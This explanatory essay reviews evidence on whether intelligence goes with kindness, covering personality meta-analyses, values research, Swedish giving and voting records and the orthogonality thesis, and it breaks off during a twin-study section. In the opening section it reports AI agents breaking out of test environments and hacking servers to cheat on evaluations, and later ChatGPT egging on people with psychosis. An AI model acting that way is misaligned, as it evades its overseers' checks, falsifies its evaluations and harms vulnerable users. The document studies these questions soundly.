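# Does intelligence go with kindness, and would a small correlation hold at very high intelligence?

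## What does the question ask, and why does it matter?

Researchers in psychology, moral philosophy and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) study how intelligence relates to kindness. Intelligence here means the general ability to reason, learn and solve problems, which psychologists estimate in people with cognitive tests. Kindness means caring about the welfare of others for their own sake, and acting on it. Many people believe the two go together, at least loosely. Some infer that if more intelligent people tend to be kinder, a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task) would be kind too.

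The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), gives the reasoning behind the idea that smarter people are more moral: other things equal, they should reason and learn better and know more, and there is no evident reason why morality should be an exception. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis applies much the same idea to machines in *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI* (2026). He argues that alignment, the work of getting an AI system to act on the values people want it to have, becomes easier as the system becomes more intelligent, though he grants that it still takes deliberate training. Stuart Armstrong, however, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, took the attitudes of some highly intelligent people as a hint that their intelligence had done little to shape their ethics. Examples of a few remarkable people can probably support either view, depending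 on whom one picks.

If kindness came with intelligence, the builders of a superintelligence could worry less about its values. Otherwise, they have to make it kind some other way, preferably before it is too capable for anyone to correct. The question has also become less remote. By September 2026, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and AI agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked into servers to cheat on evaluations.

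The argument that a superintelligence would be kind because clever people tend to be kind conflates three questions. Are more intelligent people kinder than others, and by how much? Does the pattern continue far beyond the human range, where nobody has measured it? And is an average tendency enough, or do we need a guarantee that allows no exceptions? Even if bright people are on average a little kinder, the same may not hold for minds built in quite another way. Even if it does, relying on an average may be unwise, since a single very capable and cruel mind might do enormous harm.

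### Scores, spread and correlation

Psychologists usually report intelligence as an IQ score. They set the scale so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Scores roughly follow a bell-shaped curve, so about two in three people score between 85 and 115, within one SD of the average, and about one in 44 scores above 130, two SDs above the average. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, unlike a weight in kilograms, which doesn't depend on what anyone else weighs.

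The SD also makes unlike scales comparable. Someone with an IQ of 115 is one SD above average in intelligence. Someone who scores one SD above average on a compassion questionnaire is in the corresponding place on that scale, whatever its points happen to be. Write *z* for a person's distance from the average in SDs, negative for people below it. The correlation coefficient, *r*, is then an average over everyone in the sample:

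*r* = average of (*z* for intelligence × *z* for kindness)

If most people are either above average on both measures or below average on both, most of the products are positive and so is *r*. If the two measures have no straight-line relation, the positive and negative products cancel and *r* is close to 0. *r* is 1 or −1 only when all the points lie exactly on a straight line.

The same number yields a prediction. The best straight-line guess at a person's kindness, in SDs, is *r* times that person's intelligence in SDs. With *r* = 0.1, someone with an IQ of 115 has a predicted kindness one tenth of an SD above average. How much of the variety among people do such predictions capture? Statisticians measure variety by the variance, which is the SD squared. On the *z* scale the variance of kindness is 1, and the variance of the predictions is *r*², because each prediction is *r* times a quantity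 whose own variance is 1. So *r*² is the share of the variance that intelligence accounts for:

- For *r* = 0.1, the share is 0.1² = 0.01, or 1%.
- For *r* = 0.3, the share is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9%.

The remaining 99% or 91% consists of differences that a straight-line prediction from IQ misses. If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the kinder about 53 times in 100 when *r* = 0.1 and about 60 times when *r* = 0.3, compared with 50 by chance. "Accounts for" is a statistical phrase and does not mean that one trait causes the other. A comfortable childhood, for instance, might raise both scores without either affecting the other.

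### Five things that studies measure as kindness

To correlate intelligence with kindness, researchers have to measure kindness, and they have done so in very different ways. According to the review *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), some psychologists of morality emphasise reasoning, as Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg did, others behaviour, and others feeling. The relevant studies fall into five groups.

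| What the study measures | A typical measure | How a high score can occur without kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings for others | Questionnaires on compassion or empathy | A person feels for a stranger and does nothing |
| Professed values | Survey answers about equality or the welfare of others | A person gives the answer that sounds good |
| Skill in moral reasoning | Tests that ask people to judge a dilemma and justify the judgment | A person knows the right answer and does not care |
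| Helpful acts | Donations, volunteering, cooperation in games for money | A person wants a good name, or a favour in return |
| Abstaining from harm | Records of crime, violence or bullying | A person fears punishment, or lacks the opportunity |

Psychologists call conduct that benefits others prosocial behaviour, whatever the motive. The term's breadth is one reason to separate helpful acts from feelings, but the more important reason is that a mind can know what would be kind without wanting to do it, or want to do it without doing it. People with psychopathy are the standard example. As Simon Myers and Jim Everett point out in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026), such people can be highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well while feeling little motivation to follow them. Conversely, a warm-hearted person with poor judgment can give help that makes matters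 worse.

Machines may show the gap between knowing what is right and doing it more clearly. In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine could get top marks in a written ethics exam and still act on entirely different motives. Another supplement, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, notes that ChatGPT, when asked directly, will advise against egging on a person with psychosis, but has egged such people on in conversation.

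The distinction matters especially when the other variable is intelligence. A test of moral reasoning is partly a test of reasoning, so its scores would almost inevitably correlate with IQ, even if intelligence had no effect on how much people cared. Measures of compassion don't have this built-in overlap with IQ. Skill in reading other people can help someone be kind, but it can also help them be cruel, because knowing what hurts a person makes it easier to hurt them. Cruelty here means causing others to suffer, willingly or with indifference.

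### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known objection to the idea that a superintelligence would be kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The thesis, which he set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), is that a mind at more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. His deliberately odd examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever.

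In his orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality, which may include responding to moral reasons. He also allows some weak constraints on which motives can go with which levels of intelligence. A very simple mind may be unable to have very complex motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

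People often take the thesis for a denial that intelligence and motives have any connection at all. It is no such denial. A man of five feet three inches has played professional basketball, and height and basketball still go together. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, separates three claims that tend to blur:

- Almost any pairing of intelligence and motive is possible.
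- There is a substantial chance that an advanced AI would be unfriendly.
- Intelligence and motives have almost no relationship, so that learning how intelligent an agent is gives no information about what it wants.

Its author argues that Bostrom's reasoning supports only the claim about possibility. The author also ran an informal poll on what the thesis implies, and 14 of 16 respondents chose an option saying that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 picked options about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly affected the answers, but the results suggest that even interested readers are unsure what the thesis asserts.

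Bostrom concluded that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, including benevolent concern for others, though deliberate effort might produce one that does. He did not claim that a superintelligence would be unkind, or that nobody could predict its aims. He suggested that one might predict them from the competence of its designers or, if someone built it by copying a human brain, from that brain. He also did not claim that it would be easy in practice to give such a mind any goal one liked.

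So the thesis bears directly on whether intelligence guarantees kindness, and hardly at all on whether the two correlate among people. A positive correlation in humans would not refute it, and its truth would not make such a correlation less likely. On the step from people to machines, Bostrom suggests that, in the space of all possible minds, human minds form a small, tight cluster in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. If he is right, every correlation that psychologists have found comes from one small part of that space. Writers disagree about how far to discount those correlations for that reason. Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), rejected the thesis "in its practically-relevant version", while Yudkowsky and Soares expect no kindness from intelligence by itself.

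### How readily people assume the link

Outside these debates, most people seem to make the inference without any theory. Myers and Everett tested for it in nine preregistered studies, four of them pilots, with 3,895 participants. Preregistered means that they recorded their plans in advance, which leaves less room to pick out flattering results. In some studies, participants read an optimistic or a pessimistic account of how intelligent AI would become, or a description of one AI as high or low in intelligence. In others, they rated an ordinary AI, read that a breakthrough had sharply raised its intelligence, and rated it again. In each case, greater intelligence led participants to expect greater morality.

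The five main studies added a human for comparison, so participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In one study, 695 people were told that experts had found the agent's intelligence to be extremely high or very low, and then rated how moral the agent was on a seven-point scale. They rated the intelligent agents as more moral, and the description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variance in those ratings, setting aside the other factors in the design. In another study, with 739 people, Tom went from very low to superhuman intelligence by taking a pill, while OmegaAI improved through an advance in machine learning. Morality ratings again rose with intelligence, by 0.89 points more for the AI than for the man.

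"Moral" is a vague word, and participants might only have meant that a more intelligent agent would know more about right and wrong. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining a judgment. Motivation covered concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Following Bostrom, they also defined intelligence for the participants as the ability to achieve whatever goal an agent has. Under that definition, there is no direct reason to expect an agent's moral motivation to change as its intelligence rises.

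Participants still rated the agent's moral motivation higher when it became more intelligent, by about 1.07 SDs for the AI and 0.56 SDs for the man. Their ratings of moral competence rose even more. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the gain in intelligence would change each trait, on a slider from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". Participants again predicted more moral motivation, this time by similar amounts for the man and the AI.

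A simple halo effect, in which one good trait raises people's ratings of all the others, does not fit these results well. Ratings of competence moved more than ratings of motivation, and in two of the studies the ratings moved more for the AI than for the man. The difference between the AI and the man is surprising, because humans depend on cooperation with one another, which gives more reason to expect a link in humans than in machines. Participants may have assumed that an AI's developers would take care of its ethics, although the studies that described a sudden breakthrough attributed the change to intelligence alone.

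The samples were mainly British, and participants answered questions about short fictional descriptions, which may be a poor guide to how they would treat a real system. The belief is also not universal. Myers and Everett cite work by Koverola and colleagues (2022), in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when a human had gained it through brain enhancement. None of these experiments provides evidence about whether the belief is true.

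The studies suggest what the belief might lead to. In the study that measured moral motivation before and after intelligence increased, trust in the AI rose by about one SD, while trust in the man did not reliably change. Ratings of danger showed no consistent pattern across the nine studies, and in the final one participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett worry most about the effect on safety work. They credit that work, rather than intelligence itself, with the better moral record of today's more capable models, and people who think a smarter system is automatically safer have less reason to demand that the work continue.

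## Do more intelligent people have kinder characters and values?

Myers and Everett's participants expected a man who became more intelligent to have better motives as well. Psychologists have a great deal of data on whether intelligent people do have better motives, much of it collected for other purposes. Whenever researchers give the same people an intelligence test and a personality questionnaire, they can correlate the two. A meta-analysis can combine the results from hundreds of such samples into a single estimate.

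### Agreeableness and its parts

Personality psychologists often describe people on five broad traits, the Big Five. The one closest to kindness is agreeableness, the tendency to get along with others. To measure it, psychologists ask people to rate how well statements about trusting, helping and sympathising with others describe them, then add up the ratings. Its two main parts are compassion, which is concern for other people's feelings and needs, and politeness, which is respect for other people and the rules of good conduct. Some questionnaires divide agreeableness more finely.

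*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 studies of 162,636 people in total. It included only measures from four widely used families of questionnaire (NEO, BFAS, BFI-2 and HEXACO), so that a trait would mean much the same thing from one study to the next. The average correlation between intelligence and overall agreeableness was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) of −0.01 to 0.02. The table gives this result and those for some related traits.

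| Trait | Questionnaire | Correlation with intelligence | Studies | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness as a whole | NEO, BFAS and BFI-2 | 0.00 | 196 | 109,984 |
| Altruism | NEO | −0.07 | 26 | 28,635 |
| Tender-mindedness | NEO | −0.05 | 26 | 28,635 |
| Altruism | HEXACO | −0.01 | 11 | 29,659 |
| Compassion | BFAS | 0.10 | 10 | 3,044 |
| Compassion | BFI-2 | 0.01 | 4 | 1,477 |
| Honesty-humility | HEXACO | 0.02 | 23 | 32,165 |

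Honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed, is a sixth broad trait that only the HEXACO measures.

None of these correlations is large. With a correlation of −0.07, someone with an IQ of 130 would have a predicted altruism score about a seventh of an SD below average, which nobody would notice in daily life. The results also differ between scales. The correlation for altruism is slightly negative on the NEO and almost exactly zero on the HEXACO, with similar numbers of people. The BFAS figure for compassion is the most encouraging in the table, but it rests on about 3,000 people, its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.18, and the BFI-2 compassion scale shows no correlation. Anglim and colleagues concluded that "intelligence is relatively unrelated to whether someone is a kind and moral person".

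The zero correlation seems unlikely to be an artefact. The questionnaires can detect links with intelligence, since in the same data openness to experience correlated 0.17 with intelligence and the narrower trait of enjoying ideas correlated 0.25. Publication bias, the habit of publishing only striking results, is also an unlikely explanation, because most of the studies were about something else and their authors had no stake in this correlation. Anglim and colleagues also found little sign of curved relations, which a correlation can miss.

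Sex differences slightly mask the correlation between agreeableness and intelligence. Women's self-rated agreeableness was about a third of an SD higher than men's, while men in these samples scored slightly higher on the intelligence tests, perhaps because less intelligent men seldom take part in research. When Anglim and colleagues controlled for sex, the correlation rose by only about 0.02.

A better case for a positive link comes from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a long test with many parts that is regarded as close to a gold standard. In at least 16 studies that used it, with about 3,200 people in total, agreeableness correlated 0.12 with intelligence. Cruder tests could weaken a real correlation but shouldn't erase it, and studies that combined several other tests into one score, with about 29,000 people, found a correlation of 0.00. Results vary between studies by more than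 chance would explain. The estimated standard deviation of the true correlation is 0.08, so some groups may show a small positive link and others a small negative one, and any prediction has to take this variation into account.

### The disputed figure for compassion

*Personality-Intelligence Relations*, an appendix to Stanek and Ones's book *Of Anchors & Sails* (2023), reports a much larger correlation of 0.26 between compassion and general mental ability, from 17 samples with 357,568 people. If that correlation held generally, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would also be the more compassionate about 58% of the time.

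More than 99% of those people took part in a single survey, Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960. Stanek and Ones (2023) repeat the calculations without it in a companion appendix, *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent*. For compassion, 16 samples with 3,021 people remain, and the correlation falls from 0.26 to −0.01, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.06.

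Anglim and colleagues accepted only four questionnaires, all decades newer than Project Talent, so their data did not include it. Stanek and Ones sorted scales from a very wide range of questionnaires into their own list of traits. This gave them far more data, but Anglim and colleagues had already criticised Stanek's 2014 doctoral thesis for the same practice, saying that it combines measures that may differ in important ways.

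The two teams also averaged differently. Stanek and Ones weighted each sample by its size, so Project Talent almost entirely determined the result. Anglim and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies from study to study and therefore limits how much one very large sample can count. If all 17 samples had counted equally, and each of the 16 smaller ones had shown a correlation of −0.01, the average would have been about 0.00. A smaller part of the gap arises because Stanek and Ones correct for unreliable measurement, which weakens correlations. Their uncorrected figure is 0.21, and the correlations in the table above are all uncorrected.

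The two teams found similar results for agreeableness as a whole. Stanek and Ones estimate its correlation with general mental ability at −0.01, based on 375 samples with about 330,000 people.

It would be a mistake to throw Project Talent away, though. Its correlation of roughly 0.21 can't be a fluke of sampling in a group of that size, and the survey was representative, which most psychology samples are not. Samples of university students or job applicants leave out many people with low scores, and a narrow range of ability weakens any correlation. Perhaps the smaller studies missed a real link for this reason. But the arithmetic does not bear this out. Suppose the SD of intelligence in the smaller samples was only 70% of its value in the population. If the relation is a straight line, a correlation of 0.21 would then shrink to

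0.7 × 0.21 / √(1 − 0.21² + 0.7² × 0.21²) ≈ 0.15

and 0.15 lies well above anything the remaining samples allow.

The detailed Project Talent results give another reason for caution. Before correction, compassion correlated 0.23 with spelling and 0.24 with knowledge of the arts and humanities, but only 0.03 with mechanical knowledge and 0.03 with visualisation, the ability to picture and rotate objects in the mind. If general reasoning ability made people compassionate, the last two correlations should have been stronger. Verbal skill, diligence at school, or differences between girls and boys might explain the pattern at least as well.

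More able pupils also described themselves as tidier. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones report that the trait they call order correlates 0.25 with verbal ability and 0.30 with spelling. They say almost all such findings come from Project Talent, and warn that other studies may not show this. In the samples that Anglim and colleagues collected, more intelligent people were if anything slightly less orderly. So perhaps the brighter pupils of 1960 described themselves more favourably in general. Or perhaps some pupils took neither the tests nor the questionnaire seriously. Pupils who answer at random get low test scores and middling compassion scores, and if most attentive pupils call themselves compassionate, that alone produces a positive correlation.

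Politeness had a correlation of 0.00 with general mental ability, but it correlated negatively with several narrower abilities, including induction, which is finding a rule from examples (−0.12), quantitative reasoning (−0.16) and general science knowledge (−0.22). The science figure comes from only two samples, totalling about 72,000 people, so it has some of the same weakness as the compassion figure. Stanek and Ones suggest that people have limited mental energy, and that those who use it for thinking have less left for courtesy, or less need to be courteous. They suggest that compassion is worth the effort because it builds goodwill. But once Project Talent is excluded, compassion no longer has a positive correlation to explain. Politeness is also the part of agreeableness that matters less here, because people can be courteous without being kind, and the reverse.

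### Do intelligent people hold weaker moral convictions?

More intelligent people scored lower on every part of a questionnaire about what people think matters, as opposed to what they are like. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies by the psychologists Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates, with 1,320 British adults in all. They used moral foundations theory, according to which moral judgment draws on six basic intuitions: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

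Zakharin and Bates's two studies supported the hypothesis that higher intelligence goes with weaker endorsement of all six foundations. The associations were modest and similar for men and women. In the first study, 463 people filled in a questionnaire on the foundations and took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning about two weeks later. In the second, which was preregistered, 857 people did both in one session. The studies also tested three other hypotheses, which were that intelligence is unrelated to the foundations, that it goes with stronger endorsement of all of them, and that it goes with more concern for care and equality but less for the rest.

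Lower scores on most of the foundations need not mean that intelligent people are less kind. Loyalty, authority and purity have little to do with caring about others' welfare, and people have often invoked them to justify cruelty to outsiders, rebels and those who break taboos. A person who cares little about purity may well be kinder to someone whom others regard as unclean. But care is close to kindness as defined here, so a lower score on it is at least weak evidence against the idea that intelligence makes people kinder.

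The result is only weak evidence because scores on six quite different values all fall together, which suggests a common cause that has little to do with any one of them. Less able respondents may agree more readily with any statement, or more able ones may avoid the ends of the scale. Dolan mentions a more substantial explanation, that analytical thinking dampens the quick emotional reactions on which moral intuitions depend. Someone might then distrust sweeping moral statements, and agree with them less, while caring just as much about the people around them.

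Other research gives that explanation only partial support. Reynolds, Makhanova and colleagues (2020), in *Bound together for God and country*, found that people who think less analytically endorse loyalty, authority and purity more strongly, but not the foundations that protect individuals, such as care. However, they measured how much people tend to reflect, and someone who can reason well may not be inclined to do so.

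Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) found almost no correlation (−0.02) between intelligence and a preference for sacrificing one person to save several, across three studies with 675 people. If intelligence replaced feeling with calculation, one might expect more intelligent people to favour the sacrifice more, so the result counts against that idea. But moral dilemmas of this kind are a poor measure of kindness, since kind people choose both options.

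### Benevolence, universalism and prejudice

A much larger study of values points the other way. *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values* (Anglim and Marty, 2024) analysed the answers of 15,552 Australian adults who took intelligence tests and a values questionnaire when they applied for jobs. The questionnaire is based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values. Two of these, benevolence (helping people) and universalism (understanding and tolerance), concern the welfare of others. People with higher general intelligence put more weight on both, and on self-direction, and less on security, tradition and conformity.

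Hedrih (2024) points out in *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* that all of the associations were weak. Those for benevolence and universalism came entirely from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and verbal skill that people build up through education and experience. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had no link with either value. This matters for the question about very high intelligence, because people who imagine a superintelligence usually have fluid intelligence in mind.

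Differences in scoring may explain why intelligent people valued care less in one study and benevolence more in another. Researchers who use Schwartz's questionnaire usually score each value relative to the person's average rating of all the values, so a high benevolence score means the person rates benevolence highly compared with their other values. Someone who endorses every moral principle a little less than most people do can still rank helping others near the top. If so, the two findings are compatible, and the ranking is probably more relevant to what people do when values conflict. But the people in the Australian study were applying for jobs, and the more intelligent applicants may have known better which values employers like to see.

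Intelligence also seems to relate differently to the values people profess and to how they describe their own character. In a meta-analysis by Anglim and colleagues, the altruism scale of the NEO correlated −0.08 with crystallised intelligence and −0.03 with fluid intelligence, across 11 studies with about 13,000 people. So people with more knowledge and verbal skill seem slightly more likely to say that helping others is important, but slightly less likely to describe themselves as people who do it. Both differences are tiny, and they come from different samples, but education may teach people which values to profess without making them any warmer.

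Research on prejudice gives more support to a link between intelligence and kindness. The review *Does Lower Cognitive Ability Predict Greater Prejudice?* describes solid evidence that people with lower verbal, nonverbal and general ability hold more prejudiced attitudes, and willingness to judge people as individuals is part of kindness, at least towards strangers. Education complicates this evidence, as the review acknowledges, because more able people tend to get more of it, and schools and universities may discourage prejudice or teach people not to admit to it. Surveys of prejudice also tend to cover particular groups, so a person with a low score may still be hostile to groups the survey leaves out.

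A study of parents suggests that education may contribute to such differences in attitude. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views but only after college* (2026) reports that researchers asked parents about obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline, then compared their answers with their intelligence scores. Among parents who had been to college, higher ability strongly predicted rejecting traditional norms, and the link was stronger in those with more years of schooling. These questions don't measure kindness, but if intelligent people mainly learn the outlook of their surroundings more thoroughly, their values will be kind only when those surroundings encourage kindness.

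### Psychopathy and other dark traits

People can lack warmth without being disposed to exploit or hurt others, so this paragraph considers the unkind traits separately. Psychologists group three of them as the dark triad: narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), Machiavellianism (a cool readiness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (a mixture of callousness and impulsiveness). Anglim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) that found correlations close to zero between these traits and intelligence. This agrees with the correlation of 0.02 for honesty-humility, which is roughly the opposite of the dark triad.

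A few narrower results slightly favour a link between intelligence and kindness. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, people who described themselves as less manipulative did a little better on step-by-step reasoning (a correlation of 0.13) and vocabulary (0.11), and less aggressive people did a little better on tests of verbal ability (0.12). In one exception, manipulative people were somewhat better at producing many ideas quickly (0.15), though this result rests on only five samples with 1,157 people.

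So neither the evil genius nor the stupid brute is typical. If the dark traits are unrelated to intelligence, about the same proportion of people will be callous at every level of ability. For example, about 2% of people with an IQ above 130 will be among the most callous 2% of the population, just as in any other group.

Some psychologists add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, to the dark triad as a fourth trait. It is the trait closest to deliberate cruelty. A near-zero correlation between intelligence and the other three traits doesn't show that intelligence is also unrelated to sadism, because someone may exploit people without enjoying their pain. Questionnaires given to ordinary volunteers also include few people with severe forms of any of these traits, so the averages mostly reflect differences between mildly and moderately selfish people.

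### How far can we trust people's descriptions of themselves?

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. Intelligent people may be better at working out which answer looks good, and at giving it when something depends on it. Anglim and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis by Schilling and colleagues (2021) that seemed to show this. Among real job applicants and volunteers pretending to be applicants, agreeableness correlated 0.06 with intelligence, slightly more than in earlier research. But in Anglim and colleagues' own data, the correlation was −0.02 when the stakes were high and 0.01 when they were low. So faking by intelligent applicants probably doesn't distort the agreeableness figures much, though it might still affect answers about values.

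Intelligent people may also describe themselves differently without any wish to deceive. The clearest case is modesty, which correlates −0.08 with intelligence on the NEO and 0.01 on the HEXACO. Anglim and colleagues examined the individual statements to see why the results differ. More intelligent people were more likely to see themselves as better than some others, but no more likely to endorse the statements that express real arrogance. The NEO scale includes a few statements about ordinary self-confidence, which lower its correlation. A person who does well on tests has some grounds for confidence, so the NEO figure probably reflects the wording more than a fault of character. The small negative correlation for altruism on the NEO may have a similar cause, since it nearly disappears on the HEXACO.

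Then there is plain inaccuracy. People are not very good judges even of their own intelligence: according to a meta-analysis that Anglim and colleagues cite, self-rated and tested intelligence correlate only about 0.33. Suppose that people judge their own kindness no better than that, and that their errors have nothing to do with how intelligent they are. Then

observed correlation = 0.33 × true correlation

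and we can work backwards. The confidence interval for agreeableness ends at 0.02, so the true average correlation would be at most about 0.06. For agreeableness, then, inaccuracy alone can't be hiding a strong link. For compassion there is more room. The BFAS figure of 0.10 would imply a true correlation of about 0.30, while the figure of −0.01 that Stanek and Ones found without Project Talent would still imply none. Each of those estimates comes from only about 3,000 people.

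The assumption about errors could be wrong in either direction. If intelligent people hold themselves to a higher standard, or compare themselves with unusually considerate friends, they will underrate their own kindness and the true correlation will be higher than the observed one. If they flatter themselves, it will be lower. The observed correlation for agreeableness is zero, so harsher self-judgment could be hiding a real positive link only by cancelling it almost exactly, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence. Ratings by friends and colleagues would help settle this, as would records of what people give and whom they harm.

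## Do more intelligent people behave more kindly?

Researchers in Sweden can compare men's intelligence with their behavior, because almost all young men once took intelligence tests for military service. Every resident has a personal identity number, which links the test scores to tax, election and court records. These studies are far larger than most questionnaire studies and don't depend on how people describe themselves. They also give more support to the idea that intelligence goes with kindness. More intelligent Swedish men give to charity more often, vote more often and have fewer convictions for violence. Kindness may not explain these differences, since a man can do all this without caring much about other people.

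### Giving, voting and cars in Sweden

Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, used records on about 1.2 million men born between 1951 and 1979. At 18 or 19, the men took the military's intelligence test, which covered logical reasoning, verbal ability, spatial ability and technical comprehension. More than 90% of the men in each year's cohort enlisted, and they had a reason to try hard because better scores led to more attractive posts. Scores also agree closely with those on a similar test taken between the ages of 50 and 65, so they are a fair guide to the men's intelligence decades later, when Elinder and Erixson studied their conduct.

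The military sorted the scores into nine bands. Band 1 corresponds to an IQ below 76, band 5 to one between 96 and 104, and band 9 to one above 126, and two bands make roughly one SD. Elinder and Erixson compared the bands on three kinds of conduct:

- whether the man made at least one gift of 200 kronor (about 20 dollars) or more to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015, which the charity itself reported to the tax agency
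- whether he voted in the 2009 election to the European Parliament, when turnout was 45.5%
- whether anyone in his household owned a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015

Giving, voting and having an eco-friendly car all became more common with every step up in intelligence from band 1 to band 9. Men in the top band were more than five times as likely to give as men in the bottom band, more than three times as likely to vote, and almost twice as likely to have an eco-friendly car. In Elinder and Erixson's working paper, each additional SD of intelligence was associated with an average rise of 7.1 percentage points in giving, 12.8 in voting and 1.7 in having an eco-friendly car. Relative to how common each behavior was, those are rises of 41%, 30% and 14%. The published figures are almost the same, at 40%, 31% and 14%, according to Uppsala University's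 *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society*.

A rise of 41% is less dramatic than it sounds. Only about 17% of the men gave, so one extra SD of intelligence takes the chance from about 17% to about 24%. To compare this with the correlations for personality traits, divide the rise by the SD of a yes-or-no outcome, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) when a share *p* of people do the thing in question:

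*r* ≈ 0.071 / √(0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 0.19

The same calculation gives correlations of about 0.26 for voting and 0.05 for cars. The correlation of 0.19 for giving means that intelligence accounts for about 4% of the variance in who gives. On the fitted line, a man with an IQ of 130 has roughly a one in three chance of having made a recorded gift. Still, 0.19 is well above the zero correlation that Anglim and colleagues found between intelligence and agreeableness.

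Within the test's range, there is no sign that extra intelligence stops making a difference. But band 9 groups everyone above 126 together, so the data can't show whether the trend continues among the exceptionally gifted. The trend also can't stay linear indefinitely, because nobody's chance of giving can exceed 100%.

Elinder and Erixson repeated the analysis for about 3,200 women who had volunteered for military service. One SD higher intelligence went with 6.8 points more giving and 8.9 points more voting, but had no clear link with cars. Women who volunteer for the army are hardly typical, though the similarity to the men's results suggests that the pattern isn't limited to men.

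For both sexes, these results don't fit well with some of the questionnaire findings. Among Australian job applicants, only knowledge and verbal skill went with valuing benevolence. But in Sweden, the two strongest predictors of all three kinds of conduct were the verbal test and the logic test, which was the best of the four measures of general reasoning. In a separate survey of 581 of the men, one SD of intelligence went with 0.15 SDs more self-reported altruism, whereas the altruism scales in standard personality questionnaires show no such link. A survey that small can't outweigh tens of thousands of answers to those questionnaires, and Elinder and Erixson cite a multi-country study by Falk and colleagues (2018) that found only 0.04, although it relied on people's ratings of their own mathematical skill.

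### How far do these acts measure kindness?

Elinder and Erixson claim only that each of the three acts has a prosocial element, not that any is mainly prosocial. Giving is the most clearly prosocial of the three, because it costs money and most of the benefit goes to strangers. But the approved charities included some that promote scientific research as well as some that help people in need, and the gifts in the tax register made up only 47% of what these charities received. The register also omits coins put in collecting tins, loans to neighbours and money sent to cousins. If less able men do more of their giving in these ways, the register exaggerates the difference in giving between them and more able men.

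Voting is a weaker measure of kindness, because a man who votes to cut help for the poor counts the same as one who votes to increase it. Interest in politics also probably explains much of the link with intelligence, especially in an election in which more than half the electorate didn't vote. Still, a single vote almost never decides an election, so a purely selfish person has little reason to vote, and economists often class voting as a contribution to the common good. The cars usually cost more than similar conventional ones and pollute less, but people may also buy them to save on fuel or because they like new technology, and the man's wife may have bought the car.

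*Altruism, bequests and charitable giving* (Elinder, 2019), the final report on the project that funded this research, describes a related study, which found that Swedes with higher cognitive ability got vaccinated against COVID-19 sooner and in greater numbers. The difference almost disappeared where the authorities booked an appointment for each person instead of leaving people to book their own. Apparently most people with lower ability were willing to get vaccinated, but having to book had held them back. So although vaccination also protects other people, the difference in uptake may not reflect a difference in concern for others.

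Intelligent people may also give more to charity partly because they are better at carrying out their intentions. The gifts in the Swedish register cluster at 2,400 kronor a year, which probably reflects standing monthly payments of 200 kronor, and setting one up takes some organisation. Two people may be equally sorry for the victims of a famine, but the more intelligent one may be more likely to donate. The money helps the victims whatever the reason it was given, but the same competence would also help a person with cruel intentions carry them out.

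### Comparing twin brothers

An intelligent son tends to have intelligent parents, who may also have taught him to give. To remove such influences, Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers. There were 5,890 pairs in the working paper and 5,786 in the published article, as Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports. The calculation amounts to this for each pair:

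difference in giving = *β* × difference in test score + *γ* × difference in personality + chance

Subtracting one brother's values from the other's cancels out whatever they share, such as their parents, their home and usually their school. *β* is then how much more the brighter twin gives per SD of intelligence. Only twins who differ in intelligence contribute to the estimate, but in 70% of pairs the brothers were at least one band apart. The personality score comes from a psychologist's assessment at enlistment and covers emotional stability, sociability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

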